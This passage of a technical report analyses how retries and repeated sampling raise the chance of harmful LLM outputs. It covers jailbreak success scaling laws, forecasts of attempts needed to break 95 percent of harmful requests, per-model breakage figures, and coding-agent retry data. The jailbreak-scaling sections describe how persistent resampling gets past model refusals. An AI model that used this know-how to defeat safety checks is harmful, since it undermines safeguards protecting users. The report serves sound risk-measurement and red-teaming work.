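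The choice between counting wordings and counting requests can move r almost from one end of its range to the other. Suppose that for one request in ten, a tenth of the wordings always fail, and that no other wording ever fails. P is again 1 percent. An analyst who counts wordings sees the same pattern as System B, with an r of 1. An analyst who counts requests finds that one request in ten fails 10 percent of the time, which matches the early sketch of System C, with an r of 0.09.

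Neither analyst is wrong, but their values of r apply to different kinds of retry. If software resends a stored prompt after an error, the text is identical each time, so the r for exact prompts applies. If a customer rewords a request to the shop, the r for requests is the better guide, provided the tester's rewordings resemble the customer's. A report of r should specify whether the value is for exact prompts or for requests.

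### Two uses of "epistemic"

Several papers call one part of the variance aleatoric (another spelling of aleatory) and the other epistemic. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question in several paraphrases. They call the variation between paraphrases epistemic and the variation between answers to one paraphrase aleatoric, and they use the epistemic share of the total to measure how sensitive the model is to wording. That share has the same form as r, calculated for a single question.

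Cox and colleagues borrow the terms from work on neural networks with uncertain parameters, but treat the phrasing of a question, rather than the parameters, as uncertain. They use "epistemic" for the model's uncertainty about what a question means, while this report uses it for what an analyst does not know. If an analyst has measured p(x) exactly for every paraphrase of a question, no epistemic uncertainty about those probabilities remains in this report's sense. The probabilities still differ between paraphrases as much as before, and Cox and colleagues would still call that variation epistemic.

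Zhou and colleagues use the words in a way closer to the usage here. They call the error in a benchmark score epistemic when it comes from the limited number of problems. Testing more problems reduces that error but not the variance between the problems themselves. They add that someone who cares only about the 99 problems tested should not treat the differences between them as uncertainty.

For a forecaster who does not know which prompt will arrive next, the between-prompt variance of System C is aleatory, like the within-prompt variance. Ten thousand more answers would leave the between-prompt variance at 0.00099, but would reduce the analyst's epistemic uncertainty about whether P is 1 percent and r is 0.1.

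## How asking again raises the chance of a harmful output

The intraclass correlation, r, describes only pairs of answers to the same prompt, so it isn't enough to calculate the risk from a hundred answers, which depends on the full distribution of p(x) across prompts. Users ask again after a refusal, and software resends requests, so an estimate of the risk based on one answer per prompt can be far too low in actual use.

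### Repeated attempts at one prompt

Suppose a program sends prompt x to a model k times and samples a fresh answer each time. Each answer is harmless with probability 1 − p(x). The draws are independent, so all k answers are harmless with probability (1 − p(x))ᵏ. The any-of-k probability, the chance that at least one of the k answers is a failure, is what remains:

$$\Pr(\text{any of } k) = 1 - (1-p(x))^k$$

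This is the OR-gate rule with k equal inputs. If p(x) is 0.001, the probability of at least one failure is 1 percent in ten attempts, 9.5 percent in a hundred and 63 percent in a thousand. When k × p(x) is well below 1, the any-of-k probability is close to that product. At k = 1/p(x), it is about 63 percent for any small p(x). The refund prompt has a failure probability of 0.132, so the probability of at least one improper refund is 51 percent in five attempts and 76 percent in ten.

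The formula applies only if every attempt is a new random draw. If the server uses a fixed seed and adds its numbers in a fixed order, all k answers are identical, and a thousand attempts carry the same risk as one. The formula also assumes that p(x) stays the same across attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* and exclude methods in which each attempt builds on the last. Someone who reads a refusal and adjusts the next request is sending a different prompt, with a different failure probability.

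Researchers who compare jailbreaks sometimes overlook the effect of k, the number of answers sampled per request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89 percent of requests and a rival on 31 percent. The first method was counted as successful if any of 392 answers to a request succeeded, while the rival had only one answer per request. The two percentages are not comparable, because a prompt with only a 1 percent chance of a harmful output per answer would produce at least one in 392 answers 98 percent of the time.

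Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature. At least one answer succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88 percent on that model. The two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 requests asked for nothing harmful, so neither figure is a good measure of danger. The similar results still suggest that much of the success credited to a jailbreak can come from the number of attempts.

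### Averaging over prompts

The single-prompt formula needs p(x), which an analyst seldom knows. For a prompt picked at random from the system's traffic and sent k times, the any-of-k probability is the average over prompts:

$$\Pr(\text{any of } k) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p(x))^k\right]$$

Systems A, B and C are equally risky at the first attempt, but their any-of-k probabilities soon separate:

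| Attempts at one random prompt | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 6.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.0% | 20.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% | 47.1% |

In System A every prompt has the same risk, so the single-prompt formula applies with p(x) = 0.01. In System B, the one prompt in a hundred that always fails will fail on the first attempt, and further attempts don't raise the chance of a harmful output.

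For a Beta(a, b) distribution such as System C's, Beta(0.09, 8.91), the chance that k answers are all harmless is a product of k fractions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p(x))^k\right] = \frac{b}{a+b}\times\frac{b+1}{a+b+1}\times\dots\times\frac{b+k-1}{a+b+k-1}$$

Each fraction is the probability that the next answer is harmless, given that all earlier ones were. For System C the first is 8.91/9, or 0.99, and the second is 9.91/10, or 0.991. After 100 harmless answers the next fraction is 108.91/109, so the chance of a failure on the 101st attempt is 0.08 percent, down from 1 percent on the first. The prompt has not changed, but 100 harmless answers are evidence that it is one of the many low-risk prompts.

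An analyst who puts P into the single-prompt formula gets 63 percent for all three systems at 100 attempts, which is about three times too high for System C and 63 times too high for System B. Any error is an overestimate, because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p for k above 1, and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. For example, if one prompt never fails and another fails 2 percent of the time, their average is 1 percent. In 100 attempts, the first has no chance of failing and the second has an 87 percent chance of failing at least once, which averages 43 percent. Two prompts that each fail 1 percent of the time would give 63 percent. Both pairs produce the same number of failures on average, but more of the unequal pair's failures are repeat failures on the same prompt, which the any-of-k probability does not count.

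For two attempts the size of the error is exactly the between-prompt variance:

$$\Pr(\text{any of } 2) = 1-(1-P)^2-\mathrm{Var}[\,p(x)\,]$$

With more attempts, P and the variance are no longer enough to determine the chance of a harmful output. The early sketch of System C, in which nine prompts in ten never fail, has the same P as the Beta version and nearly the same r. Its any-of-100 probability is 10 percent, half that of the Beta version, and more attempts cannot raise the chance above 10 percent.

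The same mistake can be made in reverse. In System C, 20.5 percent of prompts fail at least once in 100 attempts. Solving the single-prompt formula for the failure probability using that figure gives 0.23 percent, but the true average is 1 percent.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed this separation in real models. They sent 100 harmful requests, 49 times each, to two Llama 2 chat models under each of 49 sampling settings. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 attempts more likely.

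### Why the average follows a power law

A prompt is broken once at least one of its answers has failed. The chance that a single prompt remains unbroken shrinks exponentially, because each attempt multiplies it by the same factor, 1 − p(x). The average of this chance over many prompts shrinks more slowly. Two earlier research teams had each found a power law, in which the unbroken share falls by a fixed factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. One team had language models solve mathematics problems, and the other ran automated jailbreaks.

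Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how exponential decay on every prompt can produce a power law on average. They reanalysed both teams' data, which covered 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. In the jailbreak data, each attempt sent a new variant of the request, so each probability applies to a request rather than to an exact prompt. The decay was exponential on every problem and request, as the formula predicts, so the power law had to come from how success probabilities are distributed across problems and requests.

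Their theorem concerns the prompts with very small p(x). Let f(p) be the density of p(x) across prompts, and suppose that near zero it behaves like $C p^{a-1}$ for some positive constants C and a. Then, for large k,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p(x))^k\right] \approx C\,\Gamma(a)\,k^{-a}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. A second theorem gives the converse. If the average follows a power law with exponent a, the density near zero must have this form, provided that it is reasonably smooth there and no prompts sit at exactly zero.

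The reason is easiest to see at a particular k. After 1,000 attempts, a prompt that fails once in 100 answers is almost certainly broken, while one that fails once in 100,000 has only a 1 percent chance of being broken. The unbroken prompts are therefore mostly those with p(x) below about 1/k. If the density is $C p^{a-1}$, the share of prompts below 1/k is proportional to $k^{-a}$. For the exact constant, the proof replaces (1 − p)ᵏ with $e^{-kp}$, which is accurate for small p, and substitutes u = kp:

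$$\int_0^\infty C\,p^{a-1}e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,k^{-a}\int_0^\infty u^{a-1}e^{-u}\,du = C\,\Gamma(a)\,k^{-a}$$

Prompts with larger p(x) contribute little to the unbroken share because nearly all of them are already broken. If p(x) were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unbroken share after k samples would be 1/(k + 1), a power law with exponent 1. If every prompt had a p(x) of at least 1 percent, the share would decay exponentially too, because there would be no lower-risk prompts to slow the decay.

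The fitted exponents were well below 1. For the mathematics problems they rose from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. For the harmful requests they ranged from 0.26 to 0.49 across six commercial models of 2024. The fitted curves give these shares of broken requests for four of them:

| Model | Exponent | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.492 | 69% | 89% |
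| GPT-4o | 0.395 | 55% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.312 | 44% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.256 | 14% | 34% |

Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law. The share of requests broken rose faster than any power law allows, and all 159 requests broke within the sampling budget. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, since the model had no group of nearly unbreakable requests to produce the slow decay. They are less sure why the other models do have such a group, but they conjecture that people who design test sets choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat curve. If they are right, the power law partly reflects how people build test sets, and ordinary traffic need not follow it.

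### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testing every prompt thousands of times is expensive, so researchers usually extrapolate by plotting results for small k on logarithmic axes and extending a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues explain why this goes wrong. The points on the line are not independent, because they come from the same answers, and some are much noisier than others. A more serious problem is that the straight line assumes a power law, which holds only for large k, and a small test may never reach that range.

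Extrapolating from a few attempts can greatly underestimate the share of prompts that have not yet produced a harmful output. Suppose this share is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.1 after k attempts, which gives 95 percent after one attempt and 13 percent after ten. A straight line through those two points on a log-log plot predicts 0.24 percent after 1,000 attempts. The formula gives 2.6 percent, because the second term shrinks slowly and by then makes up nearly all of the total.

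Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta-binomial distribution to the counts of successes, as described for estimating r, and calculate the any-of-k probability from the fitted a and b. When checked against 10,000 answers per problem, their predictions followed the measured curve much more closely than those of the straight-line method. They also suggest drawing more of the samples from the hardest prompts, since telling a p(x) of 0.25 from one of 0.75 does not help a forecast for large k. Their variance formula implies that the most useful prompts to sample have p(x) near 1/(2k), so a forecast for 1,000 attempts would focus on prompts that fail about once in 2,000 answers. On their real data, they could not clearly separate the benefit of this sampling plan from that of the better fit.

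Feng and colleagues built a similar method, called SABER, for automated jailbreaks. If p(x) follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, its density near zero is proportional to $p^{a-1}$, so the share of prompts still unbroken after N attempts falls as N to the power −a. Once a tester has measured the unbroken share after n attempts and estimated a, a short formula predicts the share after N:

$$\text{unbroken}_N \approx \text{unbroken}_n \times \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

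In System C, 79.5 percent of prompts have produced no harmful output after 100 attempts. Multiplying that share by (1/10)^0.09 gives a prediction of 64.6 percent after 1,000 attempts, and the exact value is 65.0 percent.

Feng and colleagues tested the prediction method on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, using 159 harmful requests, three automated jailbreak methods and two automatic judges. They sampled 10,000 attempts per request for each of the 12 combinations of model, jailbreak method and judge. They then used only 100 of those attempts to predict the result for 1,000, and compared the prediction with the measured result. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, and the largest was 6 points.

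A simpler method, used for comparison, puts each request's observed success rate directly into the single-prompt formula and averages the results. Its forecasts were off by 12.04 points on average and were never too high. A request with no success in 100 attempts gets an estimated probability of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. But a request with a true probability of 1 in 500 has an 82 percent chance of no success in 100 attempts and an 86 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000. Most of SABER's remaining errors were also underestimates, which are the worse kind of error in a safety forecast.

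SABER's calculation can also be run in reverse to predict how many attempts it takes to get harmful outputs for 95 percent of the requests. For three combinations, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The exponent also explains why rankings change as the number of attempts grows. Under one judge, the distributions fitted to attacks on GPT-4.1-mini give one jailbreak method an average success probability of 27 percent per attempt, with an exponent of 0.16, and another 15 percent, with an exponent of 0.37. The second method was ahead by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93 percent of the requests, against 75 percent for the first. The first method succeeds very often on some requests and almost never on others, so extra attempts add little. Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small exponent means risk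 grows quickly, but their formula implies the opposite. The safety ranking of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also reversed in the Angell study as the number of answers grew, so a ranking based on one answer per prompt may not hold for users who keep trying.

### Prompts that never fail, and prompts from elsewhere

A Beta distribution gives every prompt a nonzero chance of a harmful output, so the share of prompts that have produced one approaches 100 percent as attempts grow. If some prompts cannot fail, that share levels off below 100 percent. For example, if 30 percent of prompts cannot fail, it can never pass 70 percent. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with an extra parameter for the share of prompts that cannot fail, but they did not use it in their predictions.

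Whether a prompt can have a p(x) of exactly zero depends on the sampling settings. Nucleus sampling can bring p(x) to zero by removing unlikely tokens, and a filter that blocks certain requests can do the same. In practice, the difference between zero and a tiny p(x) may not matter much. If p(x) is one in a trillion, 10,000 samples will almost certainly contain no harmful output, so the curve will seem to level off even if it would rise again after billions of attempts.

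A judge's false alarms can hide a levelling-off in the curve. Nguyen and colleagues warn that picking among many answers amplifies these false alarms. Random false alarms add up over repeated answers, as they could have done in the Angell study. Prompts that never fail would gradually appear to fail, and the measured curve would keep rising towards 100 percent. To find out whether a curve levels off, a tester has to check the flagged answers, especially on prompts that were flagged only once or twice.

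The Beta shape fit the data fairly well. In Feng and colleagues' statistical tests of fit, nine of their 12 combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. They attribute the poor fits to borderline results or to unusually many requests that almost never or almost always succeeded. The predictions for the two that failed were still off by only 0.5 and 2.3 points. However, a poor fit near zero would cause larger errors in a longer forecast, such as one from 100 attempts to 1,000.

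Fitted values of a and b describe one set of prompts, run against one model and scored by one judge. Across the 12 combinations, a ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, and in one case changing only the judge moved it from 0.81 to 0.54. The forecasts were only somewhat less accurate with less data. The average error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40, but those smaller sets were random subsets of a single test set. An analyst who fitted a and b to harmful requests would have to fit them again for a shop's customer messages, because those prompts come from a different population. Forecasting the riskiest prompts that a deployed system will receive is harder and needs other methods.

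### One user asking a hundred times, or a hundred users asking once

The average over prompts applies when someone sends one randomly chosen prompt k times. If k users each send a prompt of their own, chosen independently from the same traffic, each answer is a failure with probability P, and the answers are independent of one another. The any-of-k probability is then

$$1-(1-P)^k$$

whatever the spread of p(x). Putting P into the single-prompt formula is correct in this case. Feng and colleagues draw the same distinction between a stream of separate harmful requests and repeated attempts at a single one.

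Many services lie somewhere between the two. If m users each send their own prompt j times, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - \left(\mathbb{E}[(1-p(x))^j]\right)^m$. This is how the risk from 100 answers depends on who asks for them:

| Who sends the 100 requests | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, 100 times | 63.4% | 1.0% | 20.5% |
| Ten users, 10 times each | 63.4% | 9.6% | 50.4% |
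| 100 users, once each | 63.4% | 63.4% | 63.4% |

The expected number of failures is 100 × P = 1 in every cell, but the failures cluster differently. A user who asks System B 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing no failures and a 1% chance of seeing only failures. An operator needs only P and the number of answers to calculate how many harmful answers to expect. The any-of-k probability is the chance that a given group of answers contains at least one failure, and calculating it also requires knowing how many of the answers share a prompt.

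Counting users can mislead because the text of the prompt links the answers. When 100 customers press the shop's refund button, they make 100 attempts at one prompt, and the first row of the table applies if the shop does not know that prompt's p(x). If one customer rewords a request ten times, those attempts fall somewhere between the rows, because the wordings share a request and probably some of its risk.

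## Whether a retry protects against failure

Asking again is dangerous when a single harmful answer is enough to do damage. Some systems instead use retries to prevent harm. They check each answer, discard a bad one and ask again, so harm occurs only if every attempt fails. Engineers call this redundancy, as with a standby pump that starts when the main one stops. A fault tree represents it as an AND gate with one leaf per attempt.

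The multiplication rule for AND gates applies only if attempts are independent, and repeated attempts at one prompt may not be, because they share the prompt. If an assistant fails on 1 percent of prompts, the rule would give a chance of 1 in 10,000 that two attempts both fail and 1 in a million that three do.

### The chance that every attempt fails

For one known prompt x, the probability that k attempts all fail is p(x)ᵏ, as long as each attempt is a new random draw. The refund prompt, with a failure probability of 0.132, fails twice in a row 1.7 percent of the time and three times in a row 0.23 percent of the time. On a fully deterministic server, a retry repeats the first answer and gives no protection.

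An analyst who does not know which prompt will arrive has to average over prompts. The all-of-k probability, the chance that every one of k answers is a failure, is

$$\Pr(\text{all of } k) = \mathbb{E}\left[p(x)^k\right]$$

The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so for two attempts

$$\Pr(\text{all of } 2) = P^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\,p(x)\,]$$

The multiplication rule estimates the chance that both attempts fail as P², where P is the average failure rate across prompts. This leaves out the between-prompt variance in failure probability, which is never negative, so the rule can underestimate the risk but never overestimate it.

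Dividing by P, the chance that the first attempt fails, gives the chance that the retry fails too. The variance equals r × P(1 − P), where r is the intraclass correlation, so

$$\Pr(\text{retry fails} \mid \text{first attempt failed}) = P + r(1-P)$$

The first retry fails 1 percent of the time in System A, 10.9 percent in System C and 100 percent in System B. In System C, a failure is evidence that the prompt is one of the few risky ones. Each further failure strengthens that evidence, so the next attempt fails 19 percent of the time after two failures and 26 percent after three.

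| Attempts | All fail in System A | All fail in System B | All fail in System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 917 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 4,800 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 60,000 |

The figures for System C come from its Beta(a, b) distribution, for which the all-of-k probability is a product of k fractions:

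$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(x)^k\right] = \frac{a}{a+b}\times\frac{a+1}{a+b+1}\times\dots\times\frac{a+k-1}{a+b+k-1}$$

P and r determine the result for only two attempts. In the simplified version of System C, one prompt in ten fails 10 percent of the time. After two failures, a third attempt still fails 10 percent of the time, so all three attempts fail for 1 prompt in 10,000.

### Programs written by separate teams

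Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. They hoped to protect aircraft and reactors by having several teams write the same program separately and running all the versions together. If the versions failed independently, a few mediocre programs would make an extremely reliable system.

In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee showed why this hope was too optimistic. They considered the population of all programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. They called θ(x) the intensity of coincident errors, but later writers call it "difficulty", because many teams' programs fail on an input that is hard to handle.

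Two programs picked at random from this population fail independently on any particular input x, each with probability θ(x). On a randomly chosen input, the chance that both fail is the mean of θ(x)², which is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance of θ(x). Eckhardt and Lee proved that the programs fail independently on a randomly chosen input only if θ(x) is the same for practically every input.

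They illustrated this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under it, each lands tails with probability 0.5, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give.

The gap can be far larger when failures are rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example with five possible inputs. The input that makes up 99 percent of use has difficulty zero, and the other four have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A random program fails with probability 0.0058. Squaring this gives 0.0000336 for two programs failing together, but the true probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. When one program fails, the other fails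 on the same input 64 percent of the time.

Real programs behaved much the same way in a 1980s experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Littlewood and colleagues recount. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. This dependence reduced the benefit of redundancy, but groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were still ten times as reliable on average as single versions.

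The theory also applies to a language model if one sampled answer replaces a program and p(x) replaces θ(x). The theory assumes independence on each given input. Littlewood and colleagues point out that supporters of separate development might see this as an ideal they could not reach, but it holds exactly for fresh random draws from a frozen model.

### Retrying with something changed

A retry can also go to a different model, or use a different wording. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the formula for versions that teams wrote by different methods, and it applies equally to two models. If their failure probabilities on prompt x are $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$, with averages $P_1$ and $P_2$, then

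$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = P_1 P_2 + \mathrm{Cov}[\,p_1(x), p_2(x)\,]$$

The covariance is positive if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. If it is negative, both fail less often than they would if their failures were independent. Two attempts by one model can't have a negative covariance, because the covariance of p(x) with itself is its variance, which is never negative. An operator choosing a backup model therefore needs to know how much its failures overlap with the main model's, as well as how often it fails.

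Changing the input gives less predictable results. Ammann and Knight, in an experiment described by Littlewood and colleagues, took inputs on which a program had failed and reran the program on slightly altered versions. Depending on the fault, it failed again 0 to 99 percent of the time. Angell and colleagues found that risk varies widely across rewordings of a single request, which suggests that the results of rewording a prompt before a retry could vary just as much.

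### How often coding agents recover

Programming agents provide the best data on retries because automatic tests can decide whether an attempt succeeded. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) compares the success rates of two agents, USEagent and OpenHands, with the rates expected if attempts were independent. If an agent solves a share s of its tasks in one try, independent attempts would solve a share 1 − (1 − s)⁵ within five tries.

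| Agent | Solved in one try | Prediction for five tries, if independent | Solved within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| USEagent | 33.2% | 86.7% | 49.5% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 79.0% | 44.1% |

The measurements come from *Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025), whose test set contains 1,271 tasks, including fixing bugs, writing tests and writing new functions. Both agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The one-try rates cover all the tasks, and the five-try rates cover a random sample of 295. The choice of sample could shift the five-try rates by about six percentage points either way, much less than the gaps of 37 and 35 points.

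Each retry started fresh, with no record of the earlier failure, so Yang attributes the gaps to differences in difficulty between tasks. Difficulty varied partly by kind of task. USEagent solved 45.6 percent of the bug-fixing tasks in one try but only 6 percent of the tasks that called for a complete new function. Applying the independence formula to each of the five kinds of task and averaging the results lowers the prediction from 87 to about 78 percent. Most of the remaining gap must come from differences between tasks of the same kind. USEagent also ran at temperature zero, which makes repeated attempts more alike and raises r.

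*SWE-agent* (2024) reports six separate runs of a GPT-4 agent on a set of software problems. A single run solved 17.9 percent of the problems on average, and 32.7 percent were solved in at least one of the six runs. If the runs were independent and had the same chance of success on every problem, the six-run figure would be 69.5 percent. A Beta distribution of problem difficulty, fitted only to the results for one and two runs (r = 0.60), predicts 29.8, 31.6 and 33.0 percent for four, five and six runs. The measured figures were 29.7, 31.3 and 32.7 percent, so differences in difficulty are enough to explain these results.

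*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) takes a similar approach to reasoning models with a limited number of tokens per answer. It builds on the method of Kazdan and colleagues, replacing the independence formula with a beta-binomial model and letting the distribution's average depend on each question's predicted success rate.

### The context-contamination model

Many agents keep a failed attempt in the conversation when they retry, so the next attempt has a longer prompt with its own failure probability. Yang argues that the record of the failure makes further errors more likely, and calls this context contamination.

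In Yang's model, an attempt consists of T steps, and it succeeds only if every step does. Each step of the first attempt goes wrong with probability ε₀. After a failure, the error rate rises to ε₁ and stays there for all later attempts. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability $s_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T$ and each later one with the lower probability $s_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

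$$\Pr(\text{success within } K) = s_0 + (1-s_0)\left[1-(1-s_1)^{K-1}\right]$$

The first term is the probability that the first attempt succeeds. The second is the probability that it fails and at least one of the K − 1 later attempts succeeds. If contamination has no effect, $s_1$ equals $s_0$ and the formula reduces to the independence formula.

Yang tests the model on results that Verdent published for its own coding agent in its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. The benchmark contains 500 real software problems that human developers had checked for solvability. The agent solved 76.1 percent in one attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If the attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6 percent within three, 17.4 points more than it did. Yang's model matches the measured 81.2 percent to within 0.1 percentage points, with later attempts succeeding only 11.3 percent of the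 time. Assuming eight steps per attempt, Yang calculates that errors are 7.1 times as likely at each step after a failed attempt.

The close match is not evidence for the model. Yang sets $s_0$ to the one-attempt result and then chooses $s_1$, the only remaining free parameter, to reproduce the only other number, so the model could match both exactly whether or not its explanation is right. The factor of 7.1 also depends on the assumed number of steps, and would be 3.7 with one step per attempt.

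The interpretation of the data is also uncertain, because Verdent says that the agent had "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but not whether the failed attempts stayed in its context. If each attempt started afresh, earlier failures could not have contaminated later attempts.

A model without contamination fits equally well. Suppose failed attempts don't affect later ones, and the agent's chance of success varies across tasks according to a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.761 and a + b of about 0.235. This also gives success rates of 76.1 percent in one attempt and 81.2 percent within three.

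| Attempts | Solved, if only contamination matters | Solved, if only difficulty matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 2 | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 10 | 91.9% | 85.1% |

The difficulty model requires an r of 0.81, well within the range that Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems. Publishing the result for two attempts would hardly have helped, because a difference of 0.8 points is only four tasks out of 500. Ten attempts could distinguish the two pure models, but could not distinguish two mixtures of contamination and difficulty.

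### An experiment that would separate them

An experimenter could separate them by retrying every task on which the agent's first attempt failed. The agent would get several fresh retries, with an empty context and the original files restored, and several more with the failed attempt still in its context. Because both kinds of retry use the same tasks, difficulty cannot explain a difference between them.

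Verdent's agent failed its first attempt on about 120 tasks, and the two explanations predict very different results for a fresh retry. If contamination is the only cause, clearing the context restores the original 76.1 percent success rate, and about 91 of the tasks would succeed. If difficulty is the only cause, the failed tasks are mostly hard ones, and only about 17 would succeed. Retries that keep the failed attempt in context would succeed at similar rates under both explanations, 11.3 percent for contamination and 14.5 percent for difficulty, so testing only those retries would not distinguish the two.

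The USEagent tests show why the pairing matters. In one set of 100 tasks, USEagent received problems that other agents had failed to solve, along with the failed solutions. It solved 8 percent, compared with 45.6 percent of the ordinary problems from the same source. It often kept working on the failed solution even when the change was in the wrong place, which looks like contamination. But the tasks were also harder than average, since other agents had already failed on them. USEagent also attempted the same problems without the failed solutions, as part of the ordinary set, but the published results don't include a separate success rate for them.

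Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, come closest to the experiment. They first ran an agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agent succeeded in 68 percent of runs, solving 77 problems every time and 28 never. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 7 every time and almost certainly would have solved each problem at least once. About 58 percent of the failed runs were on the 28 problems it never solved, so difficulty limits how much even a fresh retry can help.

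For problems that the agent solved between two and six times out of eight, Shen and colleagues rebuilt the exact state of the agent and its files at points along failed runs. They resumed the run many times from each point to measure its remaining chance of success, and compared this with a fresh start that had the same number of steps left. Restarting once a fresh start was clearly better raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, and real restarts confirmed the advantage. A run's history can therefore reduce its chance of success on a task that the agent is able to solve. We can infer little about ordinary retries from the size of the gain, because the researchers chose restart points where a fresh start had the advantage and left out tasks on which retries are hopeless.

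*AgentRewind* (2026) uses the paired design to compare two recovery methods, only one of which can go back to an earlier point. Both methods start from identical copies of one failed state and receive a record of the failure, so the comparison cannot measure the effect of removing that record.

### What a recorded failure does to the next attempt

Gumaan (*Feedback That Backfires*, 2026) measured contamination directly in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In a simulated office, each model had to write a command to a software tool, such as a request to look up a contact. Gumaan compared the probability of a particular faulty command before the attempt with its probability after the transcript showed the command and its error message. Among four candidate commands, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

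To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. This still produced 83 percent of the effect, so most of the harm came from having the text of the command in the context, where the model could copy it. When the software described the failure without quoting the command, the effect shrank by 76 percent.

Yang recommends deleting the failed attempt, calling this "always beneficial". In Gumaan's tests, deletion produced the most repetition of any method, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats as the standard transcript and no change in task success. The models used greedy decoding, so restoring the original context made them produce the original command again. Yang's proof assumes that each fresh attempt is a new draw, which is not true under greedy decoding.

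Within each model family, the larger version had a weaker tendency to repeat. Gumaan's fitted trend reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan argues against relying on the figure. How strong contamination is in the much larger models that companies deploy remains unknown.

### When a retry adds risk

Whether a retry belongs under an AND gate depends on which answers trigger it. Suppose the shop's software treats a refusal as an error and asks the assistant again, for up to three attempts in total. A late refund request then gets an improper refund if any of the three answers grants one, so the attempts belong under an OR gate. This raises the probability of an improper refund from 13.2 percent for a single answer to 1 − 0.868³, or 34.6 percent. If the software instead caught every improper refund and retried,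 all three answers would have to fail, so the attempts would belong under an AND gate and the probability would be 0.23 percent.

The protective version needs a checker, and checkers make mistakes. If a checker wrongly accepts a bad answer with probability e, and its mistakes on different answers are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of m bad answers is

$$1-(1-e)^m$$

The shop's payment check misses one improper refund in ten, so with a single answer an improper refund gets through 1.32 percent of the time. If the software asks again after each rejection, up to three answers in all, this rises to 0.0132 × (1 + 0.1188 + 0.1188²), or 1.50 percent, where 0.1188 is the chance that an answer is bad and the check rejects it. Retrying adds little risk here because the assistant usually gives a correct answer on the next attempt, which ends the loop. On a prompt that always fails,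 as in System B, no correct answer ends the loop, and the chance that a bad answer gets through rises from 10 percent with one attempt to 27 percent with three and 65 percent with ten.

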